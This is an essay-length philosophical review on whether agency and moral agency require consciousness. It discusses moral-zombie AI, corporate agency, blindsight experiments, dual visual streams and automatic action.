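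She doubts that engineers could build a full functional equivalent of a human moral agent, because she thinks nobody can write morality down as a set of rules. A programmer might tell a machine never to make people cry, as a stand-in for not making them suffer. Vaccinating children makes them cry, so the programmer adds an exception, but the new rule then fails in another case the programmer didn't foresee. Semler answers a similar argument by other philosophers. If morality can't be reduced to rules, she says, the problem lies in how people program machines, not in the machines' lack of consciousness. Like humans, a nonconscious agent needn't follow a set of rules.

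Véliz says she is more concerned about a practical risk, that if people treat algorithms as moral agents, those who design and deploy them will escape blame and grow reckless. Punishing the machine would achieve nothing either, because locking up a robot that doesn't value freedom would only be for show. This is a good reason to be careful about calling a machine a moral agent, but it is not evidence that the machine isn't one. Blaming the machine also doesn't have to excuse the people who designed or deployed it. If a manager orders a clerk to lie, both are responsible.

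### Could it understand what is bad about pain?

Semler imagines a team trying to build a moral agent without consciousness. On her view, the agent can have the beliefs, desires and intentions it needs for intentional action without having experiences. The team must then give it moral concepts, responsiveness to moral reasons and moral understanding.

For Semler, having a concept roughly means being able to use it appropriately and accurately. Her standard is fairly high, since someone who can think that dogs are cute and cats are scary should also be able to think that cats are cute, and someone with moral concepts should be able to distinguish moral rules from mere conventions. Concepts such as equality and democracy don't seem to require any particular feeling. Pain is the hard case, but Semler distinguishes a first-person concept of pain, which includes what it feels like, from the third-person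 concept we use to think about other people's pain. A robot with only the third-person concept could know that people in pain want it to stop, that causing pain is bad, and how pain affects what people do. Semler thinks this would be enough for the robot to know its obligations.

Raffaele Rodogno, a philosopher Semler discusses, thinks that nobody can fully grasp the concept "morally wrong" without moral emotions. He compares someone who lacks them to a blind woman with a device that identifies the light frequencies of whatever she touches. She can draw most of the conclusions about colour that sighted people can, but he says she can't grasp why certain colours go with calm or tiredness, because the connection depends on how the colours look. Semler replies with Frank Jackson's thought experiment about Mary, a scientist who knows every physical fact about colour but has spent her life in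 a black-and-white room. Philosophers argue about whether Mary learns anything when she first sees red, but according to Semler they take it for granted that she already had the concept of red.

The Mary case helps Semler's argument less than it may seem. Véliz can allow that the zombie has a concept of pain, just as Mary has a concept of red, and still say that it lacks the part that matters morally. How pain feels is a large part of why inflicting it is wrong, whereas how red looks has little to do with ethics. A zombie might know that pain is bad only in the way I might know a film is bad because a reliable friend told me.

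Semler does not think moral understanding depends on this missing part. She borrows a list of abilities from the philosopher Alison Hills. Someone who understands why an act is wrong can follow an explanation of why, give one in their own words, and apply the same reasoning to similar cases. None of these abilities involves feeling anything. Semler also gives examples of people understanding what they have not experienced. A person who has never been a refugee can see that being one matters morally, and we can see why it is wrong to make an octopus suffer without any idea what its suffering is like.

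These examples don't refute Véliz, who asks only for some acquaintance with pleasure and pain, which everyone in the examples has. They would refute the stronger claim that we must have had an experience to understand its importance. We may care about the octopus because we know what our own pain is like. Semler sees this gap and concedes that her view is somewhat speculative, since no existing being has moral understanding without consciousness.

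She does raise a good question for Véliz about how a small amount of experience could make so much difference. In another of her examples, Mel has been sad but doesn't necessarily understand depression, and a depressed friend could fairly object if Mel claimed to. So it is not obvious how a little pain would help anyone understand the whole range of human suffering. It would be strange if a single toothache made a moral zombie a moral agent when it was the only thing the zombie ever felt. Véliz suggests that there may be a threshold of sensitivity to pain and pleasure below which a being can't have moral emotions, and she could say that one toothache falls short. She would still have to explain what a being above the threshold can understand that the zombie can't.

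### Could a moral reason move it?

Semler divides responsiveness to moral reasons into three abilities. In one example, Aleks can take a short route home that would injure a bystander or a longer one that would injure nobody. He has to notice that the injury is morally relevant, count it as a reason against the short route, and be able to change what he does because of such reasons. Semler argues that a nonconscious robot could do all three. It could learn about the injury from someone's description, or from its knowledge of what happens in a brain in pain, and it could give the injury weight in its decision.

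She then imagines a nonconscious agent that believes helping a stranger is morally right and wants to do what is morally right. When it helps the stranger, she says, it acts for a moral reason. This example probably fails Arpaly's test, since the stranger's need is presumably what makes helping right, whereas the agent is moved by the thought that helping is right. But the example is easy to repair, because Semler also thinks a nonconscious agent could want other people to be well off. If it helps because it wants this stranger to be well off, its reason for helping matches the reason that makes helping right.

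The disagreement is then about whether a being without feelings could want that. Véliz holds that an agent can respond to reasons only if it can "*feel* the pull of reason". Semler accepts that this is how moral decisions often go in people, but thinks Véliz mistakes what is common for what is necessary. People sometimes follow their reasoning when they feel no pull, or when they feel pulled equally in two directions. Feelings can also lead them astray. Semler cites the roboticist Ronald Arkin, who claimed that unmanned weapons might behave more ethically than soldiers because fear and frustration would not cloud their decisions. Some feelings do get in the way of good decisions, but a soldier who overcomes his fear to protect a civilian may do so out of concern for her, and that concern may be a feeling too.

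Semler also argues from the widespread rejection of psychological egoism, which in its hedonistic version is the view that people do everything to maximise their own pleasure. If people sometimes help others for the others' sake, she says, then moral motivation can exist without feeling. This doesn't follow, because Véliz's claim is about what moves people, which may be a feeling even when their aim is someone else's good. A father who gets up at night for a sick child isn't doing it for pleasure, but worry may still make him get up. Semler has a stronger argument when she appeals to Kantians, who hold that reason can lead someone to follow the moral law independently of desires and feelings.

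Véliz calls her view Humean because Hume held that beliefs alone can't move anyone to act morally. Semler's account of desire is also called Humean. They agree that a belief needs another inner state to produce action, but disagree about whether that state has to be felt. If it doesn't, then a robot that believes the stranger is hurt, and has an inner state that leads it to help, already has a moral motive. To deny this, Véliz needs a theory on which desires depend on feeling. She applies the same standard to the AI researcher Steve Omohundro's prediction that advanced AI systems will develop "basic drives" to protect themselves and acquire resources. She thinks "drive" is figurative here because the machine would feel no urge.

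Véliz also uses psychopaths to answer the suggestion that algorithms would be moral agents if they were intelligent enough. Psychopaths can be highly intelligent and can report what other people think is right, but they show no genuine remorse. Véliz follows the philosopher Neil Levy in holding that they are not full moral agents. Because psychopaths feel pain, she does not claim that sentience is enough for moral agency. She thinks that moral agency may also require emotions such as guilt and compassion, and that a being without sentience could not have those emotions.

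Elisa Aaltola compares psychopaths with autistic people. Psychopaths are good at representing what others feel (cognitive empathy) but do not share the feeling (affective empathy), while autistic people show the reverse pattern in the studies she relies on. She concludes that moral agency requires affective empathy, which a zombie could not have. Semler offers two other explanations of how psychopaths behave. They may be moral agents who know what is right and behave badly anyway, or they may not be moral agents because they are poor at governing themselves rationally, a failing unrelated to empathy.

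Psychopaths are a poor stand-in for moral zombies because they differ from ordinary moral agents in their behaviour as well as their feelings. In Semler's version of the zombie case, a zombie that has harmed someone can explain why the harm was wrong and offer compensation. If psychopaths regularly did the same and intended to keep doing so, people might be less sure that they are not moral agents.

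### Is it fit for praise and blame?

Semler expects readers to object that she has watered down moral agency and that her robot is not truly a moral agent. She replies that it meets her definition, since it can act for moral reasons and be responsible for what it does. If someone says that only conscious intentional actions count, she asks why those actions are special and warns that this requirement might disqualify everything people do unconsciously. This is not much of a problem for her opponent, who can use her own distinction between having moral agency and exercising it to say that a moral agent must be capable of consciousness but need not be conscious of every act.

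She concedes that she won't convince people who put emotions at the centre of responsibility, as P. F. Strawson did. Facal reports that Alexis Morin-Martel, another speaker at the Montreal symposium where Sebo presented his three levels, used Strawson's distinction between two ways of dealing with people. From the participant stance, we treat others as answerable for what they do and expect explanations and apologies. From the objective stance, we treat them as things to manage. A moral zombie could explain itself and say it was sorry, but whether this would be a real apology depends on whether an apology requires remorse.

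Levy and Alex Madva disagree about this kind of case. Levy holds that responsibility requires no kind of consciousness beyond access consciousness. Madva thinks a responsible agent must also be capable of experience. Levy's view explains many ordinary excuses. If a nurse gives the wrong dose because a label was misprinted, we excuse her because she didn't know what was in the bottle, regardless of what seeing the label felt like. But this example is about whether someone who is already a responsible agent is to blame on one occasion. Madva can accept the excuse and still say that a being with no feelings is not the sort of thing we can blame.

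On any view, some responses to wrongdoing would be out of place with a zombie. Semler admits that there is no point in praising a zombie to make it happy, but thinks it could still deserve the praise. In a footnote, Véliz assumes that every moral agent is also a moral patient, meaning a being that deserves moral consideration. If only sentient beings are moral patients, then no moral zombie could be a moral agent, though Véliz does not use the assumption to argue for this. Semler would rather question the assumption, and allows that there might be moral agents to whom nobody owes anything.

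### Companies and other groups

People already blame some things that don't seem to feel anything. An oil company pursues goals, changes its plans when it loses in court, and may be morally guilty of a spill. On a theory like Dennett's, it can have beliefs and desires. Yet few people think the company has any experiences beyond those of its individual employees. If the company is a moral agent, sentience is not necessary for moral agency.

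Semler notes that theories of group agency often count corporations as moral agents without claiming that they are conscious. She does not rely on groups in her own argument, because a defender of the consciousness requirement can reply that a corporation has conscious members and that their consciousness makes group agency possible.

A group's view can nevertheless differ from the view of most of its members. Suppose a company's three directors have agreed to close a plant if it is leaking and the leak is dangerous. They vote as follows:

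| | Is it leaking? | Is the leak dangerous? | Should the plant close? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Director A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Director B | Yes | No | No |
| Director C | No | Yes, if there is one | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If the board's rules bind it to the majority's answers to the first two questions, it will close the plant even though two of the three directors think it should stay open. So we can't always infer a group's decision from what most of its members want. But every vote comes from someone who can feel. The company may show that the thing we hold responsible need not itself have feelings, but it doesn't show that anything could be responsible if nobody involved had feelings. Véliz could revise her premise to say that nothing can value unless it, or some part of it, can feel, which would include companies but still exclude an algorithm with no feeling parts.

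Leffler (2023), in *Zombies incorporated*, rejects the example at an earlier stage, arguing that corporations are "zombie agents", which mimic real agents but lack mental states. He still sees practical reasons to include them, to a limited extent, in our practices of holding one another responsible, and thinks we may sometimes do so as a bluff. If he is right, people's blaming of oil companies is weak evidence that the companies are moral agents. List, by contrast, tentatively argues in *Group agency and artificial intelligence* that AI systems, like corporations, might bear responsibility under certain conditions.

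### Agents that are not moral agents

Only some of Véliz's reasons support the compromise view that a moral zombie acts but is not a moral agent. Her claims that a robot has no desires, and that a zombie's goals are not its own because nothing moves it, count against much more than its moral actions. A zombie with no desires couldn't help a stranger for a reason, but it couldn't go to the barber's for a reason either. Someone who accepts the compromise therefore has to rely on Véliz's claim about understanding, and say that the zombie can want the stranger's pain to stop but doesn't understand what is bad about it. The zombie would then be like a toddler who speaks very well. Semler's case is also weakest on understanding, as she more or less admits when she says that her argument about it is not definitive.

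Her argument about moral reasons is harder to resist for anyone who already accepts that the zombie acts intentionally. If the zombie can help a friend move house because it wants the friend to be settled, it is hard to see why it couldn't help a stranger because he needs help. A follower of Smithies would object earlier, by denying that the zombie has any beliefs to act on. Companies that were agents but not moral agents would not be a counterexample to Véliz, who does not deny that nonsentient things can act.

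Patricia Gautrin, a doctoral researcher in AI ethics at the Université de Montréal, used Chalmers's zombie at the same symposium in May 2026. According to Facal, she noted that if agency requires phenomenal consciousness, even highly sophisticated AI systems may fail to be genuine moral agents. That follows because a moral agent has to be an agent, though a system could act without being a moral agent. Gautrin contrasted this view with functionalist ones, which hold that moral agency depends on processing information, weighing alternatives and making decisions in ethically relevant situations. She built on John Sullins's work to suggest that artificial systems might acquire a morally relevant kind of agency through their social roles and autonomous decisions.

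She also proposed that designers borrow from virtue ethics and try to give AI systems good dispositions, whether or not the systems could ever be conscious. Véliz could accept this as advice to engineers. A robot that reliably returns lost wallets is better than one that keeps them, but on Véliz's view the people who built it deserve the credit.

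## What do blindsight and other unconscious seeing show about action?

Zombies are imaginary, but neuropsychologists have spent half a century studying real people who respond correctly to things they say they cannot see. This ability, called blindsight, follows damage to the primary visual cortex, an area at the back of the brain that processes signals from the eyes. Damage on one side leaves people blind, by their own account, in the opposite half of their visual field. Some philosophers conclude from these cases that action doesn't need experience. Others point out that these patients do little with the unseen information, and conclude that experience is what turns information into a reason to act.

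### Correct guesses

DB, the first blindsight patient studied at length, lost his right primary visual cortex when surgeons removed a tumour. Lawrence Weiskrantz and colleagues showed him a striped circle in his blind left visual field, and he said he couldn't see it. When they pressed him to guess whether the stripes were horizontal or vertical, he was right 90 to 95 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance, as Stanbury reports in *Do we have Unconscious Perception?* (2020).

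Another patient, GY, lost nearly all of his left primary visual cortex in a traffic accident at the age of eight. *Blindsight Is Qualitatively Degraded Conscious Vision* (Phillips 2021) describes a 1997 experiment in which a black circle flashed during one of two brief intervals and GY had to say which. At two positions in his blind field, when he knew where to expect the circle, he chose correctly on 98 and 97 per cent of trials, but he reported being aware of something on only 65 and 62 per cent.

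These abilities are narrower than they sound. DB could tell an X from an O, but he did no better than chance when two figures were made of lines at the same angles, so he probably wasn't detecting shapes. GY could identify a patch as red or green almost perfectly, but not if the patch came into view slowly. The researchers who found this concluded that people with blindsight detect events that stand out to varying degrees, not colours or objects.

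TN is a rarer case because both sides of his brain are damaged, so he has no good half of the visual field to rely on. Beatrice de Gelder and colleagues reported in 2008 that he walked down a corridor unaided and steered round obstacles. Phillips notes that the case is controversial, but on the face of it TN's walk was more like ordinary action than like guessing in a laboratory.

Monkeys can't say whether they see anything, so Alan Cowey and Petra Stoerig devised a non-verbal test for monkeys with damage to the visual cortex on one side. *Insects and the Problem of Simple Minds* (Allen-Hermanson 2008) describes the two tasks. In the first, the monkey pressed a button, a spot of light flashed on one side of a touchscreen, and the monkey had to touch the place where the light had appeared. The monkeys were highly successful on both sides. In the second, some trials had no light, and on those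 the monkey had to touch a white square that was always on the screen. Uninjured monkeys did so correctly. The injured monkeys also touched the square when a light had flashed on the side affected by the damage. Cowey and Stoerig concluded that the monkeys could locate lights that they classed as absent, much as DB could describe stripes that he said he couldn't see.

But no monkey located a light and classed it as absent on the same trial. Christopher Mole and Sean Kelly objected in 2006 that the second task is more complicated, so the monkeys might have failed to notice lights that they would have noticed in the first. The blog Conscious Entities describes Allen-Hermanson's later proposal for a single task. The monkey is shown an X, an O or nothing. It can press a green button marked X or O to report "something there", or a red button marked X or O to report "nothing there". A monkey with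 blindsight should press the red X button when shown an X. The blogger suspects that any monkey would be baffled by having to indicate which letter wasn't there. Allen-Hermanson also doubts that inattention explains the original result, because monkeys with this damage fail to recognise even ripe fruit in the blind field, which a monkey is unlikely to overlook.

### Why doesn't the patient reach for the glass?

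The psychologist Anthony Marcel wrote in 1986 that a thirsty blindsight patient makes no spontaneous attempt to grasp a glass of water in the blind field. His remark is the basis for an argument that experience matters to agency:

1. Patients rarely do anything about stimuli in the blind field unless somebody prompts them.
2. If the information gave them a reason to act, they would sometimes act on it unprompted.
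3. So the information gives them no reason to act.
4. What the information lacks is experience.
5. So perception needs experience in order to give people reasons.

Marcel's example is poor because nobody with blindsight could recognise a glass by its shape, even when guessing. Allen-Hermanson repairs it by supposing that a light flashes wherever there is a glass. A patient could learn that the light marks a glass and, when prompted, guess where the light is, but the flash alone still wouldn't make him reach.

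The first premise has exceptions. TN's walk is one, if the report is right. Another is Helen, a monkey whose visual cortex had been almost entirely destroyed. The psychologist Nicholas Humphrey found that she gradually learned to move about freely, avoid obstacles and pick currants off the floor without being asked to guess. Allen-Hermanson suggests that human patients need prompting partly because they don't know what sort of response to make. Asking "horizontal or vertical?" narrows their options to two. A frog strikes at any small thing that moves across its view because its nervous system permanently limits its options.

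Phillips questions the second premise. People consciously hear the hum of a computer fan and see shadows and reflections without acting on them, so a failure to act on something doesn't show that it isn't experienced. This is true, but a thirsty person usually does act on a glass of water she has noticed. The better question is whether the patient acts for a reason when prompted.

DB certainly answers on purpose. He wants to do what the experimenter asks, believes that saying "horizontal" or "vertical" will do it, and says one of them. It is harder to explain why he says that word rather than the other. On the standard causal theory, the state that causes an intentional action also has to justify it from the agent's point of view, and from DB's point of view nothing favours either word. The philosopher Fred Dretske therefore denied that information in the blind field can serve as a justifying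 reason. Phillips replies that the information guides a voluntary choice rather than a twitch, and that this strongly suggests the information is the patient's reason, even if he would never cite it.

Each of them is right about part of the case. Someone who calls "heads" on a coin toss also makes a voluntary choice without a reason for that option, but no information about the coin guides her. Information about the stripes does guide DB, so his choice is less arbitrary than hers, though it seems no more reasonable to him. If the experimenters told him his score, he would have an ordinary reason to trust his guesses. But he would be relying on himself as he might rely on a thermometer, and he still couldn't see why this answer is the right one.

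He might have a belief about the stripes without knowing it. Allen-Hermanson mentions experiments in which a word in the blind field, such as "river" or "money", affected how patients understood the spoken word "bank". Something in them had processed the meaning of a word they denied seeing. Allen-Hermanson thinks their guesses may express beliefs they are unaware of. He doesn't commit himself, because an ordinary belief about water helps a thirsty person get a drink and these states don't.

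### Separating experience from access

The fourth premise is the weakest. The patient's information about the glass comes without experience, but he also mostly can't use it in reasoning or in freely controlling what he does and says. This alone would explain why he doesn't reach for the glass, so blindsight can't show whether the lack of experience or the lack of access to the information matters. Conscious Entities makes a related point about zombies. A zombie says that it sees the glass, just as its human twin does, whereas a blindsight patient says that he doesn't. So whatever the patient is missing affects his behaviour, and it can't be only the experience that zombies lack.

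Block's imagined case of superblindsight is meant to separate access to information from visual experience. In it, a blindsight patient learns to prompt himself instead of waiting for an experimenter to do it. Eventually the thought that there is an X on his left comes to him, as the solution to a problem might, and he relies on it as he does on anything else he knows. If he is thirsty and there is a glass on his left, he reaches for it. He still insists that nothing on that side looks like anything to him. He has access to the information without any visual experience of it.

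Most people would probably say that he reaches for the glass for a reason. He wants water, knows where it is, and can explain himself if asked. If so, the ordinary patient's passivity was due to a lack of access, and the argument that experience supplies reasons loses its best evidence.

But no such patient exists, and Allen-Hermanson warns against treating superblindsight as a serious possibility, given how disabled real patients are. Blindsight was originally appealing because it didn't depend on anyone's imagination. In Block's modified version, the reader is again judging an invented person, and has only Block's word that access could return without experience.

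The superblindsighter in the repaired case is also very unlike a zombie, since he consciously thinks that there is a glass on his left and consciously feels thirsty. Even Smithies, who holds that beliefs are dispositions to make conscious judgments, can agree that the superblindsighter has a belief and acts on it. The case counts against the claim that a person needs *visual* experience of a thing to act on it for a reason, but it doesn't bear on whether something with no experience at all could have reasons.

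### Do the patients see after all?

Everything so far assumes that patients have no experience of what is in the blind field. Phillips instead thinks that blindsight is conscious vision, but so faint and so unlike normal vision that patients don't acknowledge it.

His explanation comes from signal detection theory, which separates how well someone can detect a stimulus from how willing they are to report it. The theory assumes that a person's senses are always somewhat active and that this activity varies randomly around an average. A stimulus raises the average, and the person's sensitivity, written d′, is the size of that rise in standard deviations of the random variation. To answer "yes" or "no", the person also needs a criterion, a level of activity above which they say "yes".

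Suppose that a patient has a d′ of 1.5 and a criterion two standard deviations above the neutral point, which is midway between the average activity with a stimulus and the average without one. He will say "yes" on only about 11 per cent of the trials with a stimulus, and almost never on those without one. If he is asked instead which of two intervals contained the stimulus, he needs no criterion. He can pick the interval with more activity, and he will be right about 86 per cent of the time. The same signal can therefore make him look nearly blind in the first test and quite perceptive in the second. These figures are invented, but Paul Azzopardi and Cowey estimated GY's criterion at about two.

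If Phillips is right, patients should acknowledge more awareness when the question makes them less cautious. Stoerig and a colleague told GY to press a button when he *saw* something, and he almost never pressed for stimuli in his blind field. Told to press when he was *aware* of something, he pressed for stimuli across large parts of it. Another patient, SL, at first had to choose between "seen" and "guessed". She later used a four-point scale, and some of what she had called guesses turned out to be weak experiences. When she reported no experience, she did no better than chance. GY has compared a moving stimulus to "a black shadow moving on a black background", which suggests that he experienced something.

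In *Is Blindsight Possible Under Signal Detection Theory?*, Michel and Lau accept that patients are sometimes aware of something, but argue that the important cases are those in which awareness falls far behind performance. In a 2011 study that Lau worked on, the experimenters showed GY weaker stimuli on his good side so that he could tell them apart equally well on both sides. He reported awareness on 43 per cent of trials on the good side and 3 per cent on the blind side. Boredom or general caution can't explain the difference, because both figures come from the same man in the same experiment. GY was also just as willing to bet on his answers on the blind side, although his high bets there matched his correct answers less well. He seemed to know that he was doing well overall without being able to tell on which trials.

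Phillips answers that equal performance doesn't imply equal experience. A colour-blind driver may be as good at stopping for red lights as a driver with normal vision, but he goes by the lamp's position and the other driver by its colour. Likewise, GY might rely on an unusual experience on his blind side that he hesitates to call seeing. Michel and Lau reply that this is ad hoc unless Phillips can say what that experience does. A vague sense that something happened wouldn't include what happened, so it couldn't explain how GY distinguishes one stimulus from another. They also say that SL performed at chance in four of five tasks while reporting awareness more than half the time, which suggests that her awareness had little to do with the features she was judging.

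Phillips can meet the demand for at least one task. GY said that he could tell red from green because red "produced a stronger feeling". Such a feeling could help someone pick out the red patch without being a feeling *of* red, as long as red reliably made it stronger. It is less clear what feeling would let a patient judge which way a faint grating is tilted.

Both sides agree that patients have a strict criterion, but they disagree about what it affects. Ko and Lau (2012) had already described blindsight in terms of such a criterion in *A detection theoretic explanation of blindsight suggests a link between conscious perception and metacognition*. Phillips thinks it affects only what patients are willing to say. Michel and Lau think there may also be a perceptual criterion, a level that sensory activity has to reach before there is any experience at all. For example, cells in your brain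 that respond to elephants occasionally fire when there is no elephant, but you don't have a faint experience of an elephant each time. In a blindsight patient, this threshold might be set so high that activity strong enough to guide a choice never becomes experience.

GY's behaviour with stationary stimuli fits either account. Azzopardi and Cowey found that he was worse at reporting whether a stationary stimulus was present than they would have predicted from his choices between two intervals, even after they allowed for his strict criterion. They found no such gap with moving stimuli. They suggested that his criterion drifted from trial to trial when the stimulus was stationary, which would make his yes-or-no answers seem less sensitive than they were. Phillips takes this to mean that a single conscious signal could produce both kinds of answer. Michel and Lau ask why the criterion should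 drift only for stationary stimuli. They suggest that GY was sometimes aware of motion but had no experience of stationary stimuli to keep his criterion steady.

Phillips considers it an advantage of his account that it needs only one criterion and one signal. But Michel and Lau cite independent evidence that perception can shift a criterion. For example, manipulating cells in the visual cortex of mice changes how readily the mice respond but has little effect on how well they detect the stimulus. These shifts are too unpredictable for the mice to be changing their strategy. *Better methods won't achieve consensus* argues that better measurements alone will not settle the matter, because researchers first have to agree on how bias and sensitivity relate to consciousness. That seems right, since a patient who picks the correct interval and says "no" fits both theories, and finding more such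 patients would not help decide between them.

If Phillips is right, blindsight is neither an example of acting on information one doesn't experience nor evidence that such information fails to provide reasons. His account also explains why a patient with a strict criterion doesn't reach for the glass, since the patient doesn't think a glass is there. If Michel and Lau are right, information that someone doesn't experience can guide a deliberate choice between two answers.

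### The hand and the eye

Blindsight is rare, but Christof Koch and Francis Crick argued in their 2001 article "The zombie within" that unconscious vision also controls much of what healthy people do. Their view draws on work by the neuroscientists David Milner and Melvyn Goodale, who distinguish two visual pathways in the brain. Milner and Goodale think the ventral stream produces conscious vision, while the dorsal stream guides movements directly.

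Milner and Goodale's best-known patient, DF, has damage to the ventral stream from carbon monoxide poisoning. She sees colours and textures but not shapes or edges. Stanbury describes how they showed her a slot like a letter box's. She did no better than chance at saying which way it was tilted, but when they asked her to post a card, she turned it to the correct angle as she moved it towards the slot. She also opened her fingers to the right width for blocks whose size she couldn't report, and she could hike along a rocky path without tripping.

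A different experiment looked for the same split in people with undamaged brains. In the Ebbinghaus illusion, a disc looks smaller inside a ring of large circles than inside a ring of small ones. Angela Haffenden and Goodale used discs that people could pick up, in a 1998 study that Wu discusses in detail in *The Case for Zombie Agency*. When someone reaches for an object, her finger and thumb open widest about 70 per cent of the way there, and that width depends on the object's size. In one task people grasped a disc. In the other they first showed with finger and thumb how wide the disc looked. The lights went out when they released a button to start moving, so they couldn't correct their hands by looking. When people showed the apparent width, they opened their fingers wider for the disc that looked larger. When they grasped the discs, the difference in how far they opened their fingers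 was not statistically significant.

Smithies used an effect of this kind to argue that unconscious states can be about something. Wu uses it to argue that unconscious states guide action, but first he separates three claims about everyday actions such as grasping things:

- On the minimal thesis, *some* of the visual representations that directly control such actions are unconscious.
- On the strong thesis, *most* of them are.
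- On the total thesis, *all* the mental representations that control such actions, visual or not, are unconscious.

Wu defends only the minimal thesis. His argument concerns the moment at which someone begins to reach for the disc:

1. The visual state that guides her hand represents the disc as one size.
2. The conscious visual state behind her report represents it as a different size.
3. If both states were conscious, the disc would look two different sizes at once.
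4. It doesn't.
5. So the state that guides her hand is unconscious.

Her grip stayed the same while her reports changed, so the two must have differed on at least some trials. That is enough for the first premise, even if her grip was wrong for the object's size.

Mole, who rejects the idea of zombie action, criticized this use of the illusion in 2009. One of his objections is that people grasped the discs and reported their size at different times, so nobody showed that one person had both representations at once. Wu answers that the displays and lighting were the same in both tasks and that the analysis used only trials in which the illusion was working. He admits that it might have been better to measure both in a single task. Mole also suggests that a person might be conscious of both sizes without noticing that they conflict, because she thinks of one of them as "this wide" by reference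 to the shape of her hand. Wu replies that this thought would come too late, because the lights went out when she began to move, so the visual information that guided her grip had to be in place before her hand took any shape.

DF's case raises the same difficulty. She can identify a shape better than chance if she starts to reach for it, even when she answers before her hand moves. Mole says she must be seeing the shape, because her hand hasn't moved and so she can't be feeling its position. Wu points out that people can have a sense of moving slightly before they move. DF might feel the movement her brain is preparing and work out the shape from that.

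Wu's replies to Mole are good, but his first premise is less secure than he needs it to be. The experimenters found no significant difference in grip, but a small study can miss a small difference. Haffenden, Goodale and a colleague also found later that people sometimes treat the circles as obstacles, in which case the width of the grip reflects more than the size of the disc. Wu lists critics of the whole line of research, including Volker Franz and Karl Gegenfurtner, whose 2008 paper is subtitled "Consistent Data and No Dissociation". In their view, the illusion gives no good reason to think that the hand and the eye rely on different information. DF's case is better evidence for the minimal thesis, because the difference between what she can report and what she can grasp is so large.

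The strong thesis doesn't follow even if Milner and Goodale are right about the two streams. They think the ventral stream helps when people judge how hard to grip something they are lifting, when they have to wait before moving, and when the movement is awkward. Thomas Schenk and Robert McIntosh go further and find the ventral stream involved at every level of planning an action, which leaves the dorsal stream little except fast corrections in mid-movement. Milner and Goodale strongly disagree. Wu concludes that it is misleading to call people zombie agents, and that everyday action combines conscious and unconscious states, some of which account for its automatic features.

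His conclusion fits what DF does. She consciously understands the request, sees a coloured patch in front of her and intends to post the card. She doesn't experience the tilt of the slot, which governs only how she turns her wrist. Frankfurt held that guidance makes a movement an action, and DF shows that a person can guide a movement by a feature she doesn't experience, but not that a person could decide to post a card without experiencing anything.

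Wu says that philosophical zombies would be agents if the total thesis were true. But even if it were true, people might have had to learn their movements consciously before they could make them unconsciously. The evidence can't rule this out because it comes entirely from people who are conscious most of the time.

### Are bees natural zombies?

A creature that has never had any experience but still pursues goals would close that gap. Allen-Hermanson thinks honey bees may be such creatures. If they are, some minimal agents without experience exist outside thought experiments.

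Allen-Hermanson is replying to the philosopher Michael Tye, who holds that a perception is conscious if it is ready to feed directly into beliefs. Bees learn to associate colours and shapes with food, use landmarks and adapt to new circumstances, so Tye concludes that they have simple beliefs and conscious perceptions. Allen-Hermanson compares bees with blindsight patients, who also learn, since they improve with practice, and with the monkey Helen, who learned to find her way about. If that kind of learning is enough for belief, blindsight involves beliefs without experience, and bees might have such beliefs too. If it isn't enough, bees may have no beliefs, and on Tye's own theory they would not be conscious. Allen-Hermanson concludes that this kind of learning doesn't show that bees are conscious, whether or not it counts as belief.

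He finds some signs that bees respond to separate features instead of seeing whole objects. A bee can learn a flower's scent only while sitting on the flower, and an angry bee stings whatever is moving fast, without keeping track of who provoked it.

To test the idea, Allen-Hermanson adapts Cowey and Stoerig's two tasks for bees. The bees first learn to fly to an artificial flower that lights up briefly and land on it for sugar water, which they would probably find easy. They then have to report whether a flower has lit up by flying to a separate area and landing on a blue pad for "yes" or a yellow pad for "no". He predicts that an animal with natural blindsight would manage the first task and fail the second, because it could react to the light but couldn't classify the situation as one with or without a light.

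The test has the same problems as the monkey experiments and some new ones. The second task is again more complicated than the first, so a bee might fail because it can't learn a rule about pads somewhere else. An injured monkey's good side shows that it understands the task, but a bee has no good side to test, and Allen-Hermanson grants that its brain has nothing obviously like a visual cortex for an experimenter to compare or damage. The interpretation also assumes that blindsight is unconscious, which he accepts because patients report that it is. If Phillips is right that the patients have faint experiences, a bee that behaved like them might have them too.

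Even a clear result would mainly concern access. To land on the yellow pad, a bee has to retain the information that no flower lit up and use it to choose between two learned actions. A bee that can't do this can use the information in only one way. Whether the bee also has experiences is a separate question, as it was for the patient who didn't reach for the glass.

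## Do people act when they act automatically?

Healthy people also do things without noticing. William James guessed that at least 99% of what people do in a day is "purely automatic and habitual". Bermúdez and Felletti (2021) quote him in their *Introduction* to work on habitual action. They add that habit would be a huge part of human agency even if he was wrong by half, yet philosophers of action have written little about it. People use "automatic" for things as different as a commuter changing gear, a foot tapping under a desk and a man killing someone while asleep. Because people seem to act without awareness all the time, automatic action may show that agency doesn't require consciousness. This argument needs examples that are clearly actions and clearly lack awareness, which are harder to find than one might expect.

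### Where three accounts look for control

On the standard causal theory, whether a movement is an action depends on what caused it. Davidson's version requires a specific cause, as Di Nucci (2013) explains in *Action, Deviance, and Guidance*. Someone flips a switch intentionally, under the description "flipping the switch", only if she favours actions of some kind, such as those that light the room, and believes that flipping the switch would be one. A belief about turning on the light isn't enough, because it doesn't mention the switch. Automatic behaviour is awkward for this view, because a driver may press the brake forty times on the way home, and it isn't obvious that a belief about pressing the brake helped to cause each press. The causal theorist can answer that one standing belief covers every press, or that pressing the brake is part of driving home, which the driver intends. For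 Davidson, an event that is intentional under one description is an action however we describe it.

Frankfurt argued that acting requires guiding a movement while it happens, which need not involve correcting it. In a passage that Di Nucci quotes from Frankfurt's 1978 paper, a driver lets his car coast downhill without touching the controls because he is satisfied with its speed and direction. He is still guiding the car, because he is ready to intervene and could do so more or less effectively. Frankfurt calls behaviour purposive if it would adjust to make up for interference, whether or not anything interferes. The adjustment of your pupils to light is purposive in this sense, but you don't adjust them, so acting must involve something more. Frankfurt therefore requires that the agent guide the movement, and not merely some mechanism in the agent's body.

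Frankfurt's best-known example is a spider walking across a table. The spider moves its own legs, but if a boy were pulling them with strings, they would merely move. Frankfurt took this to be the same contrast as between a person raising her arm and her arm going up. If so, the contrast can't depend on higher faculties that spiders lack. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy likewise treats the spider's walk as a low-level kind of activity, unlike coughs and seizures, in which a person is usually passive. The lecture notes *Mind and Reality Lecture 12* question whether spiders really have no intentions. Some jumping spiders reach their prey by detours that take it out of sight, which at least looks like following a plan. Frankfurt could use a simpler animal, but then we would be less sure that it acts at all.

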